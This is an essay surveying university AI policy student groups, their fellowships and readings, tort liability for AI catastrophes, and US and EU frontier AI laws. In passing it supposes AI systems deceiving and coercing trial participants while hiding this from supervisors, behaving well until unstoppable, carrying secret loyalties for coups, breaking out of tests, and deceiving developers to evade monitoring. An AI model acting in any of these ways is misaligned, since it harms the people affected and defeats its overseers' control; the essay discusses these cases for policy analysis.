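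Separate tracks also make it obvious to policy students that a club wants them. In 2024–25 Georgia Tech's group offered only a technical fellowship. Yixiong and Parv say they were first able to directly include public policy students and faculty when they recruited about a dozen people to answer two federal consultations on AI. The next year the group added a policy fellowship, and 94 people applied in the autumn alone. Of these, 19 were undergraduates and 38 weren't students, whereas 67 of the 150 technical applicants were undergraduates. A shared course with a policy week might have attracted some of the policy applicants, but probably not most.

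Nobody appears to have compared the results of shared and separate courses. The closest evidence comes from Georgia Tech in the same year. By the organisers' rough figures, policy cohorts there finished at 85% of their starting size and technical cohorts at 50%. The early Harvard and MIT groups had a similar gap in 2022. If technical material makes people drop out, a course like MIT's could lose its law students by the third week.

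There are other explanations, though. Georgia Tech accepted only about 43 people for policy over the year, compared with about 126 for technical, and was more selective with policy applicants in the autumn. Its policy fellows also included a larger share of non-students, who may be more reliable than undergraduates with exams. Many fellows stopped doing the readings, and the organisers are considering moving reading time back into the sessions, as Oxford and MIT already do. Everyone who left the technical fellowship had chosen it, so their departure is weak evidence of how a law student would respond to four technical weeks out of eight.

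Career outcomes would be even harder to compare. UBC AI Safety's *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* reports that more than 50 people took part in the Vancouver group's programmes in its first academic year, but the organisers couldn't tell how much the programmes had changed anyone's career. They guessed that the effect was "significant but not huge". An easier test would be to give students from both kinds of course the same two-page bill at the end and ask them what it requires and whether anyone could comply.

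Separate tracks are probably better for students who already know they want to work on policy, as long as the club has enough applicants and someone competent to lead each track. NAISI's *Nottingham's Student-Run AI Safety Group* lists a separate organiser for each, which is sensible. MIT's model is stronger for computer scientists, because one evening on liability and chips is far better than none and takes up only one of a technical fellowship's eight weeks. A club with two tracks could also bring them together for an afternoon to run a simulation like Georgia Tech's, with a law student playing the AI company and an engineer playing the regulator.

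## Harvard Law School and Georgetown: groups for law and policy students

Some students come to AI policy through their professional training. Above the Law (2025) reported that at least 16 American law schools had student groups on AI, most of them founded in the previous two years. Many of these groups are mainly about how AI will change legal work, so their members may not hear about catastrophic risk. UCLA's group, which has nearly 150 members according to JD Journal, has held panels on AI ethics and prompt engineering.

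The Harvard Law Artificial Intelligence Association (AIA) covers both AI in legal practice and the law of large-scale AI risk. Students founded it in 2024, and its stated mission is to make sure that transformative AI is good for the world. In September 2025, Harvard Law School's Harvard Artificial Intelligence Law and Policy Association listed a talk on AI in big law firms by lawyers from Quinn Emanuel, a large litigation firm, and an introduction to the law of large-scale AI risk. The 2026 events lean further towards AI risk. Harvard Law School lists a conversation with Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and autumn talks on bills in Congress and on incident reporting by AI companies.

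AIA says it also runs reading groups, but it doesn't publish a reading list. For a structured introduction, it sends newcomers to Emerging Tech Policy, a careers guide, then to AISST's fellowship, and then to a one-to-one meeting with an AIA leader. It then lists research and placement programmes, the first three of which are for people with legal interests. LawAI's seasonal fellowship is at the top, and AIA mentions that LawAI's founders met as Harvard Law students. The two organisations are still close, since at least three of AIA's speakers in 2026 hold positions at LawAI.

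This division of labour is sensible, because law students can already learn the law from their professors, and AISST can teach what a law school doesn't. In autumn 2025, Harvard Law School offered its own reading group, *Administrative Law and the AI Revolution* (2025), which required the first-year course on legislation and regulation but no technical background.

The Georgetown AI Association (GAIA) describes itself as students and alumni focused on policies to reduce risks from advanced AI. It has an eight-week policy fellowship and expects many fellows to begin or continue AI policy work through research or internships. GAIA didn't run the fellowship in autumn 2025 and promised to bring it back in spring 2026, but it doesn't appear to have announced whether it did. It also holds socials and speaker events and offers individual careers advice.

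GAIA hasn't posted a syllabus either. The risks it names are failures in critical applications, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, so the fellowship may cover some present harms, but how many weeks each topic gets is unknown. GAIA shows the logos of 12 institutions where members have worked. More than half are parts of the federal government, including the State Department and the Treasury, whereas Columbia's list of alumni destinations had no federal employers. But GAIA's members include alumni, and some members may have had these jobs before they joined.

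### Who pays for a catastrophe

In February 2026, AIA and AISST co-sponsored a speaker series that included Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), a talk by Gabriel Weil of Touro University Law Center. Weil wants the threat of lawsuits to be the main way of governing frontier AI. The topic suits a mixed cohort because it starts with first-year tort law and soon requires estimating how likely an AI disaster is.

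Most lawsuits over accidents are for negligence, so they depend on whether the defendant was careless. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Weil explained that courts treat this question narrowly. If a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth making or whether a smaller car would have done. Similarly, a court would probably consider a complaint that an AI developer skipped a test all its rivals run, but probably not a complaint that it should have waited a year or built a different kind of system.

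Product liability, the law on defective goods, doesn't help much. A plaintiff suing an AI developer would usually claim that the design was defective, and would typically have to describe a reasonable alternative design. Plaintiffs can't do that if nobody knows how to build a reliably safe model.

Strict liability makes people pay for harm they cause even if they were careful. It applies to activities that stay dangerous even when people take care, and Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Having to pay for any harm gives people a reason to do less of the dangerous activity. Weil thinks American courts could treat the training and release of some AI systems as abnormally dangerous, but he doesn't expect them to do so unless something prompts them to.

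### A developer that can't pay

Liability falls short when a developer can't pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose that releasing a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, and that the victims could recover at most $100 billion from the developer and its insurers.

expected harm = 1/1,000 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

expected payment = 1/1,000 × $100 billion = $100 million

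The developer bears a tenth of the risk it creates. Extra safety work that cost $300 million and halved the chance of disaster would save society $500 million in expected harm, but would save the developer only $50 million under strict liability. A developer that cares only about money would therefore skip it.

Surprisingly, negligence can do better than strict liability here. If the safety work costs $80 million, a developer under strict liability skips it because the work still saves it only $50 million. Under negligence, a developer that does all the work a court would demand owes nothing if disaster strikes anyway, so it saves the full $100 million and does the work. But this requires the court to know that the work was possible and reasonable. If the court doesn't know, the plaintiff loses, so the developer had no reason to spend anything.

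The example also makes an optimistic assumption about what victims could recover. Weil believes liability insurance usually tops out at around $10 billion. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when they weigh the costs of a rule, so $10 billion would cover about 1,000 deaths. If victims could recover only that much in total, the expected payment would fall to $10 million, or 1% of the expected harm.

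Courts also tend to award less for a death than regulators would. In almost every state, relatives can sue for their own losses, but nobody can sue for what the dead person lost. Weil points out that under a literal reading of this law, damages would be zero if AI killed everyone quickly and painlessly, though he doesn't think a court would read it that literally.

### Punitive damages for near misses

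Nobody can collect after the largest disasters, so Weil wants courts to charge developers for the risk beforehand, when a smaller accident reveals it. Courts would do this by awarding punitive damages on top of compensation for the actual injury.

Weil's main example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Divided among the participants, this gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. In the earlier example, the jury in a near-miss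 case would have to add $900 million, the part of the expected harm that the developer wouldn't otherwise pay.

A $20 million award for a $100,000 injury is meant to make the developer pay. Giving it all to the injured person seems odd, and Weil has suggested that some of the money could go elsewhere.

He would combine this with compulsory insurance. The more dangerous a model's abilities, the more cover the developer would need before releasing it. A developer that couldn't find an affordable policy or enough capital of its own couldn't release the model. The requirement is partly aimed at developers who don't believe in catastrophic risk and so wouldn't fear the lawsuits. An insurer loses money if it underestimates the danger, so it should be harder to convince that a model is safe.

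### Would it work?

The scheme depends on near misses. By Weil's calculation, the developer would pay $2 billion for a $2 billion risk, but only if the trial goes wrong and the participants find out. If one such deployment in ten ended in a lawsuit, the developer would expect to pay an average of $200 million per deployment. A court could multiply the award by ten to compensate, but $20 billion is about twice what Weil thinks an insurer would cover today.

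Weil accepts that liability works badly if developers expect few warnings. He sees no strong reason to expect so few, because a system with bad aims might be impatient, or might try something ambitious and fail. But a system might also be capable enough to behave well until it can't be stopped. That case is the least likely to give a jury a case to decide, and many people in AI safety regard it as the most dangerous.

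Developers might also fix the small, embarrassing failures that lead to lawsuits and leave the larger danger alone. To prevent this, Weil would give the heaviest punitive damages in cases where preventing the small harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. This is right in principle, but the jury would have to estimate a second quantity that experts disagree about.

The first is hard enough. If the jury in the clinical trial case had put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02%, the punitive damages would have been $200 million, and at 2% they would have been $20 billion. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk rests on such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed, while a regulator has to guess in advance. He also says that errors are tolerable if they aren't systematically too high or too low. But jurors who have just heard from a hundred injured people may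 well overestimate the risk.

Existing law is a further obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could rarely prove here. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should seldom be ten or more times the compensation, and in Weil's example they are 200 times. Weil admits that courts have ignored similar advice from more prestigious scholars. He thinks legislation is a more likely route, though he says new liability statutes almost always make it harder to sue.

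Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School co-wrote the article that Weil was answering in 2024, and has since made a much longer case for negligence liability in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. He objects that strict liability charges developers for the harm they do to outsiders without crediting them for the good. Suppose a model that finds software flaws would bring society $5 billion in benefits, of which the developer would earn $500 million, and would cause $1 billion in expected harm. Society would gain from the release, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $500 million by releasing the model, so it would withhold it. Under negligence, a court could find the release reasonable.

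Weil would have the government pay for the benefits separately, through grants, tax credits or prizes. That works if officials can tell which models deserve the money. He doubts that officials know enough to write good safety rules, and it isn't obvious why they would be better at choosing which models to subsidize.

Ramakrishnan also argues that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from looking for new dangers and disclosing them. Weil's proposal seems especially exposed to this problem. Under plain strict liability, whether a company has to pay doesn't depend on its internal memos about a danger, but under Weil's version, a memo that put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% would be the plaintiffs' best evidence for a $2 billion claim. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers insisted on thorough tests, but the developer and the insurer might keep the results private. Ramakrishnan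 concludes that government bodies or neutral experts have to check developers' safety work before anything goes wrong, and has the better argument on this point. Weil doesn't oppose requiring such checks, provided they don't replace liability.

Negligence law also has gaps, which Ramakrishnan wants courts to close. If a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no claim, because negligence law mostly covers physical injury and property damage. Ramakrishnan would extend developers' duties to cases where the model does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. The proposal would also let plaintiffs take a case to a jury without further proof of carelessness if the model behaved in a clearly flawed way.

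These changes would affect present harms first. American courts already have lawsuits about chatbots and suicide before them, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle five cases about harm to teenagers. A policy fellowship whose liability week covers only trillion-dollar disasters would miss the cases now shaping the law.

### Two bills to compare

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for American states from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risk. It would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models cause at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption to critical infrastructure. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A developer that releases a model's weights would stay liable for foreseeable catastrophes for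 five years, including those caused by modified versions, according to the institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026).

The summary includes neither punitive damages for near misses nor compulsory insurance. Weil's clinical trial would fall far below the bill's thresholds, so the developer would face no new liability for it. The bill would make it easier to win a judgment after the largest disasters, but it wouldn't increase the developer's ability to pay.

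Illinois has considered nearly the opposite approach. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that Senate Bill 3444, introduced in February 2026, would shield developers from liability for catastrophic harm unless they caused it intentionally or recklessly. The threshold is 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in property damage (PPC Land, 2026). The shield would not cover smaller harms, so a merely careless developer could be liable for 99 deaths but not for 100. Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that the bill was unlikely to pass.

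A cohort could usefully spend an hour testing these two bills against the $1 trillion example. Both bills concern disasters of the same size, and neither would make the developer bear the full expected cost.

### What law, policy and international relations students add

Suppose the cohort then drafted a bill of its own, requiring developers to insure against catastrophes.

Law students would be the most useful at first. They know how to define a "frontier developer" so that a company can't avoid the rules by using a subsidiary, and how to decide who may sue. They might also remember to state that the new rules don't replace ordinary lawsuits, because judges sometimes infer that they do. But a legal education includes little probability and usually no machine learning. When Weil joined a research fellowship of 15 to 20 people in 2023, he was the only lawyer, and his mentor Alan Chan helped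 him with the technical side. Chan's paper on harms from more independent AI systems is on AISST's reading list.

Public policy students would ask who runs the scheme. An office has to decide how much insurance each model needs, and it needs staff, a budget and a procedure for appeals. These students also learn to write a two-page memo that a busy official can act on, which a law student used to 40-page briefs may find hard. They might also know the precedent from nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires power companies to carry insurance but caps what they owe, and the public bears most of the risk above the cap. Weil rejects this model for AI because engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to do the same for a very capable AI system. Policy students are usually weakest on legal authority, and can design an excellent office that no existing statute allows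 anyone to create.

Students of international relations would notice that the bill has no force abroad. A developer could move to another country, or a foreign company could release a model that harms Americans and ignore the judgment. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, above all the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, though he doubts that it is feasible. A student who has studied arms control can explain this doubt, because each government would have to let foreign courts take money from its leading companies, and would suspect those courts of favouring their own side. These students are also used to asking how each side could check the other's compliance, but they often treat a country as a single actor, which is misleading when the dispute is between a company and the people it has injured.

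None of the three would know whether the insurer's safety tests measured anything, so the group would still need someone from the technical fellowship.

It is hard to say how often such a mixed group occurs, because no student policy programme appears to have published figures on what its participants study. Georgia Tech's figures come closest, but they separate undergraduates from non-students, not lawyers from engineers. AIA and AISST could at least count how many law students take the fellowship that AIA recommends to them.

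## Illinois, Northwestern and Brown: present harms, current law and catastrophic risk

The AI Governance Reading Group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is student-led and doesn't present itself as an AI safety club. It lists algorithmic accountability, data justice, surveillance and AI policy among its subjects. Algorithmic accountability is about who has to answer for a decision that software helped to make, such as a refused loan, and how the person refused can challenge it. Data justice is about who gains and who loses when organisations collect and use data about people. UCLA DataX, a data research initiative, associates the field with the view that AI is "as much about power and public accountability as it is about technology".

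The AI Governance Reading Group at Illinois meets every two weeks to discuss readings and question guest speakers. It welcomes people from all backgrounds and doesn't require technical or policy experience. It mentions no application or end date, so it is an ordinary reading group rather than a selective fellowship. In summer 2025 it listed talks by Lav Varshney of the University of Illinois and Chinasa Okolo of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. It hasn't posted a reading list, and its events page still lists the autumn 2025 workshops as upcoming, so the group may no longer be very active. Its mission statement covers healthcare, education, national security and labour but not catastrophic risk.

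The AI Safety & Governance student group at Northwestern University covers a broader list of topics than most such clubs. It describes its purpose as combating catastrophic risks from AI, and says it holds a technical and a governance fellowship each quarter. However, the topics of its *Winter 2026 AI Governance Fellowship* included copyright law. The others were international policy, AI in warfare, preventing AI-assisted coups, regulation in the United States, China and the EU, and "power mapping", which presumably means working out who has influence over AI governance.

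The fellows met on Thursdays from 7 to 8 pm, with food, and could stay until 8:30. The organisers announced a six-week programme starting on 22 January but also gave the last meeting as 12 or 19 February, which allows only four or five weekly meetings. They wanted mainly Northwestern students but encouraged working professionals to apply, and required no background. They said a shortage of experienced facilitators kept them from accepting more people. Entry terms were similar on the technical side, where the *Spring 2025 AI Safety Fellowship* described a background in computer science or mathematics as useful but not necessary.

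The session on coups is the most unusual. Someone who wants to seize a government normally needs soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom can refuse. Tom Davidson and colleagues argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a handful of people might be enough if AI systems did that work and obeyed whoever controlled them. They were especially worried about systems with a secret loyalty to one person. Some remedies are constitutional, such as rules on who may command military AI, and others are technical, such as ways to detect a hidden loyalty. A law student could contribute a good deal here, even though the risk is catastrophic.

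Brown's spring 2026 programme is closer to Harvard's. Its nine sessions start with foundations and governance frameworks, then cover audits, compute governance, US policy, the EU and China together, and the Middle East and North Africa, and end with a guest topic and current safety work. Each session lasts two hours, about half of it for reading, and there is no work between sessions. BAIST, the club running the programme, called the outline "deeply under construction" and did not list readings or entry requirements. Brown University describes the club as concerned about catastrophic risks.

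BAIST doesn't explain why it gives the Middle East and North Africa as much time as the EU and China combined. One good reason would be that the Gulf states have the money and energy for huge data centres and want American chips for them, so the region follows naturally from the session on compute. But a facilitator could just as well spend the evening on governments that use AI to watch their citizens.

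| | Illinois | Northwestern, winter 2026 | Brown, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | Every two weeks, no end date | Weekly, 4 to 6 meetings of an hour | Weekly, 9 meetings of two hours |
| Entry | Open to all | By application, mainly students, no background needed | Not stated |
| Mostly present harms | Accountability, data justice, surveillance | Copyright | None |
| Mostly catastrophic risk | None | Coups | Audits, compute |
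| Could be either | AI policy | Warfare, international policy, regulation | US, EU, Chinese and Middle Eastern policy |

The last row is long because a title such as "US AI Policy" says little about the harms under discussion.

### The complaint about campus groups

The best-known press criticism of campus AI safety groups is a July 2023 Washington Post article, which the Anchorage Daily News also ran as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). In it, Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow, recalled that in 2018 he helped design a first-year class on human extinction. He expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but found some more interested in an AI that destroys mankind.

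Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, told the newspaper that "the conversation is just hijacked". She and other AI ethicists said the movement drew attention away from racist algorithms in mortgage lending and models that scrape artists' work without paying, and drowned out calls for remedies.

The article said Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on a talent pipeline and that student leaders could get as much as $80,000 a year. An Open Philanthropy employee replied that the half billion was roughly the organisation's total spending on AI over eight years, and that less than 5% of it, or under $25 million, went to student groups and courses. The $80,000 was for someone who took a gap year to organise full-time in an expensive city. One American organiser's typical budget was about $7,500: $2,800 for food, $1,500 for books, $200 for digital services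 and $3,000 for an annual retreat. Open Philanthropy has paid no stipends to undergraduate organisers since January 2025.

Smaller sums can still influence what students read. Anchorage Daily News quoted the launch plan of Stanford's AI alignment group, where founder Gabriel Mukobi wrote of a "funnel" for promising students and of avoiding "targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". A club that chooses its contacts this way will hear fewer objections. Much of the field's writing appears on online forums. Edwards found the posts readable but complained that they skipped the expert vetting that academic work goes through.

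Edwards said AI couldn't take over the computers needed to end humanity because there were "too many humans in the loop" and would be for 20 or 30 years. Three years later, coding agents run commands on people's computers, send emails and build whole apps. That is still a long way from ending humanity, but human involvement is shrinking faster than he expected.

### What critics have said since

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) made the academic version of this criticism in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. Its forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions reinforce each other. Their hypothetical student follows a common path, reading *Superintelligence* in a club, taking a job at an AI company and then spending evenings on the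 same forums, without ever meeting someone who doubts the premise.

Some people inside the movement agree with part of this. *University EA Groups Need Fixing* says that members of the writer's own effective altruism group did very little thinking of their own about which causes matter most, and suggests writing fellowships where they would have to. Crystal Lin, a former co-president of the University of Toronto's effective altruism club, said she quit because she disliked "how instrumental I felt" (*Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*, 34th Street Magazine, 2026). The movement's central organisation had given the club grants and mentors, and she found it hard to introduce the movement's ideas without also telling students to choose careers that fit those ideas.

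A participant in the Atlas Fellowship, a summer camp with scholarships of up to $50,000 that introduced teenagers to these ideas, went further. Alice (a pseudonym) thinks rogue AI frightens rich white men because it is the only threat they have to fear. She now leads advocacy for minority students and thinks that solving a problem takes people who know it closely. Her point about motives can't settle whether the danger is real, since people can be right for self-serving reasons. Her point about knowledge is better and applies directly to a policy club, because a cohort of computer scientists probably won't think of the ways a benefits algorithm can go wrong for a single mother.

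Funders seem to influence the field's priorities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on transformative AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributed a surge of interest in one branch of interpretability to the views of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". If funders can influence which technical problems attract interest, they can presumably influence a reading list too. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder, so at least some of the criticism comes from people Coefficient Giving funds.

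People who want less regulation also point to the same donors. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, claimed that public distrust of AI was manufactured. He cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict rules or moratoriums and traces much of their funding to a few donors. Sacks's and Gebru's views are hard to reconcile in their strongest forms, since Gebru thinks these donors distract from regulation that people need now, while Sacks thinks they are the reason people want regulation at all.

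Neither side has good evidence that clubs take students away from work on present harms. Mukobi's cause had been animal welfare. Hazem Hassan, who revived the effective altruism club at the University of Pennsylvania, had planned to become an entrepreneur and give his income away. Evan Osgood, an Atlas fellow at the same university, researches attacks on language models and also works for a charity that helps refugees leave Ukraine. None of the three left algorithmic fairness for AI safety, though three cases prove very little. The shift away from effective altruism's older causes is easier to see. Brian Berkey, a Wharton professor who joined the movement over global poverty, says the threat of extinction makes poverty look like "a rounding error" to people who give great weight to future generations.

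### Why put catastrophe first

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, gave the standard defence in 2023. He said that harms such as algorithmic racism deserve a robust response, but that the theoretical risks weren't getting enough attention from others, partly because they seemed speculative. He compared them to pandemics, which his organisation had worked on before the coronavirus.

This argument from neglect was stronger when Osgood attended the Atlas Fellowship and learned that there were only around 100 AI safety researchers in the world. Since then, applications to the MATS research programme have risen roughly twentyfold in three years, and legislators have passed laws on catastrophic risk. The field may still be small relative to the problem, but campus organisers can no longer claim that nobody is working on it.

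The argument from irreversibility has held up better. If a biased algorithm denies someone a mortgage, a court can compensate them and a regulator can make the bank fix the algorithm, but neither remedy is possible after human extinction. Some present harms are also irreversible, such as a suicide after conversations with a chatbot, but society survives them and can learn from its mistakes.

The case also holds for someone who cares only about the roughly eight billion people alive today. If AI had a 1% chance of killing half of them, the expected toll would be 40 million deaths, enough to justify a great deal of work. Critics mostly dispute the 1%, or doubt that a policy written now would reduce it. They can also object that if any tiny probability counts once the stakes are large enough, nothing else would ever get attention.

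Students should check which outcomes such probabilities cover. Hassan was moved by a forecast of 7.6% from sceptical forecasters, and compared it to a guessing game with numbers from one to 13 in which a match kills half of all people. But according to 34th Street Magazine, the forecast question also included a future in which people survive but average happiness falls below four out of ten. The chance of the mass deaths in Hassan's game must therefore be lower than 7.6%, though the forecast as reported doesn't show by how much.

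### Where the two agendas share tools

Levine also argued that the two kinds of harm have a common cause, because in both cases an AI system doesn't behave as its designers intended. This explains the harm from a biased hiring tool whose developers wanted it to be fair, but not the harm from a police surveillance system that works as intended. Much of the Illinois group's list resembles the surveillance example, and deliberate misuse is also a large part of catastrophic risk, so the argument leaves out many harms of both kinds.

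Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, would drop the division. Under the definition they examine, a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They concede that researchers and organisations often talk as though the field were only about future catastrophes, but argue that it would do better to judge every effort on its merits, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy. By that definition, the Illinois group is an AI safety group. An organiser with only eight evenings would still have to decide which harms to leave out.

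Political alliances have formed without agreement on definitions. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute had promoted a declaration of AI policy priorities whose signatories included labour unions and a conservative think tank. Its headings, such as "Keeping Humans In Charge" and "Accountability for AI companies", are broad enough to be easy to sign. The new allies don't necessarily share the movement's worst fears, and they might split if they had to vote on who pays when AI replaces workers.

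In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-developed alternative to the catastrophic view. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. Inventing a method, building products with it and getting organisations to use them are separate steps, and the last can take decades, because hospitals and banks have to change how they work and regulators limit what they can try. This should leave time to notice problems and respond. They accept that AI could do serious damage, but expect most of it to take familiar forms, such as accidents, inequality, discrimination and too much power in a few companies.

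Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience to non-proliferation. Email providers and users can defend against phishing whether or not a language model wrote the message, whereas a rule that tries to keep capable models in a few hands has to succeed everywhere. Such a rule also concentrates power, which is one of the dangers they want to avoid. Their position conflicts directly with the older BlueDot readings on chips and treaties, and the disagreement could make a good discussion topic for a cohort.

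One objection is that an AI system can do damage before most businesses have adopted it. A hacker needs only one copy of a capable model, and a company can use its newest system internally for months before selling it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders get the same tools, and that companies have commercial reasons to keep their systems under control. Their answer is plausible for software, where a company can install a fix overnight, but less convincing for biology, where vaccinating people takes much longer.

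Even so, they support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more openness from AI companies, because these help whichever forecast is right. In a joint essay later in 2025, they and several people who wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, who expect AI development to be much faster and more dangerous, agreed that transparency is valuable. American states' frontier AI laws so far also consist mostly of such measures.

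### What the frontier laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model above the state's compute threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must:

- publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and then follow it
- publish a report when they release a new frontier model, with a summary of the risk assessment
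- send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury

The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

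SB 53 lets a company set its own safety standards and mainly punishes it for failing to publish or follow them. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue. The published standards are more useful than the fine, because employees, journalists and courts can compare them with what the company does.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, with similar frameworks and the same revenue threshold. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

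The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them with fines until a year later. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Every provider needs a policy for complying with copyright law and must publish a summary of its training data. Except for some open-source models, providers must also give technical documentation to regulators on request and to companies that build on the model. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

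The same chapter of the EU law covers both present and catastrophic harms. The law's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on fundamental rights as well as on public safety. The voluntary code of practice, which most large developers use to show that they comply, specifies four risks for every such provider to assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

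So the contrast between current law and catastrophic risk no longer holds. A fellowship can spend a week on statutes in force without mentioning discrimination, and Brown's session on US policy could do that. The contrast between present and catastrophic harms holds better, at least in America. A hiring tool that rejects women falls far below California's threshold of 50 deaths or injuries, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act helps a novelist whose pirated books a company uses to train a model. Those cases fall under other laws. Congress has acted on a present harm through the Take It Down Act, which since May 2026 has required online platforms to remove sexual images published without consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request.

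AI agents make it harder to distinguish present harms from catastrophic risk. Suppose an agent breaks out of a test and into another company's computers, but nobody is hurt. The break-in is a present harm to that company and also evidence about whether developers can control their systems. California's reporting rule covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the agent exceeded its permissions without hiding it and hurt nobody, the incident might not be reportable. Students worried about either hacking or extinction would want to close that gap.

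### Autumn 2026

Incidents of roughly this kind happened in 2026, but no public syllabus for autumn 2026 appears to use them or the new laws. The Virginia AI Security Initiative, at the University of Virginia, took applications for an AI policy fellowship until 6 September, but the page advertising the fellowship doesn't list its readings. The initiative's case for AI safety focuses on existential risk and the chance that advanced AI arrives sooner than expected, so the fellowship probably emphasizes them too.

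Earlier 2026 programmes raised related questions. AISST asked its spring applicants about mandatory disclosures, and SB 53 now provides the beginnings of an answer. MIT asks in its governance week whether an "emerging patchwork" of state laws can hold developers to account. By spring 2027, the RAISE Act will be in force and California's developers will have been under reporting duties for more than a year, so a cohort could compare a company's published framework with what the company did.

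## George Washington University: an AI policy group in Washington

After the first semester of the AI Policy Accelerator (AIPA) at George Washington University, in spring 2026, its founder reported how many people had quit the programme and what the organisers had got wrong. Student groups rarely publish this information. The university has about 27,000 students, and its campus is three blocks from the White House. Many of the students want careers in government, and the few courses on AI policy fill up early, but nobody had started a student group on the subject before AIPA.

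The founder was in the last semester of a mathematics degree. He had taken BlueDot's governance course, spent a summer running AI safety workshops for the public, and joined Kairos's Pathfinder programme for club organisers. He believes that AI could cause human extinction or help someone set up a lasting dictatorship, but students could join his group without believing either, and even if they thought human-level AI was impossible. He reasoned that few students accept the strongest claims about AI, but many would agree that it is powerful and that the government needs competent people to oversee it. He would also be glad if some members came to worry about extinction.

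AIPA is a branch of the university's chapter of the Alexander Hamilton Society, a national organisation that prepares students for careers in foreign policy and national security. The chapter was already the largest international affairs club on campus. It gave AIPA a mailing list, some money and the legal standing of a registered club, so the founder did not have to file any forms. By contrast, UBC AI Safety in Vancouver stayed unofficial to avoid red tape, and its organisers then struggled all year to find rooms.

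The host also affects who attends. The society stands for strong American leadership in the world, which will appeal more to a future diplomat than to someone worried about police use of face recognition. AIPA itself is non-partisan, and its founder's rule was to follow a Democratic speaker with a Republican one.

### One semester of events

The open meetings included pizza. One meeting introduced AI policy, and another covered a dispute, then in the news, between the AI company Anthropic and the Department of War.

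Three talks followed between February and April, two of them on careers. Abigail Hoskin of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which helps technical people find jobs in government, gave one, and two visitors from TechCongress, which does the same for Congress, gave the other. In the third, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, lectured for half an hour on who should govern AI and then took questions for 40 minutes. No speaker came from a group that campaigns on catastrophic risk or discrimination.

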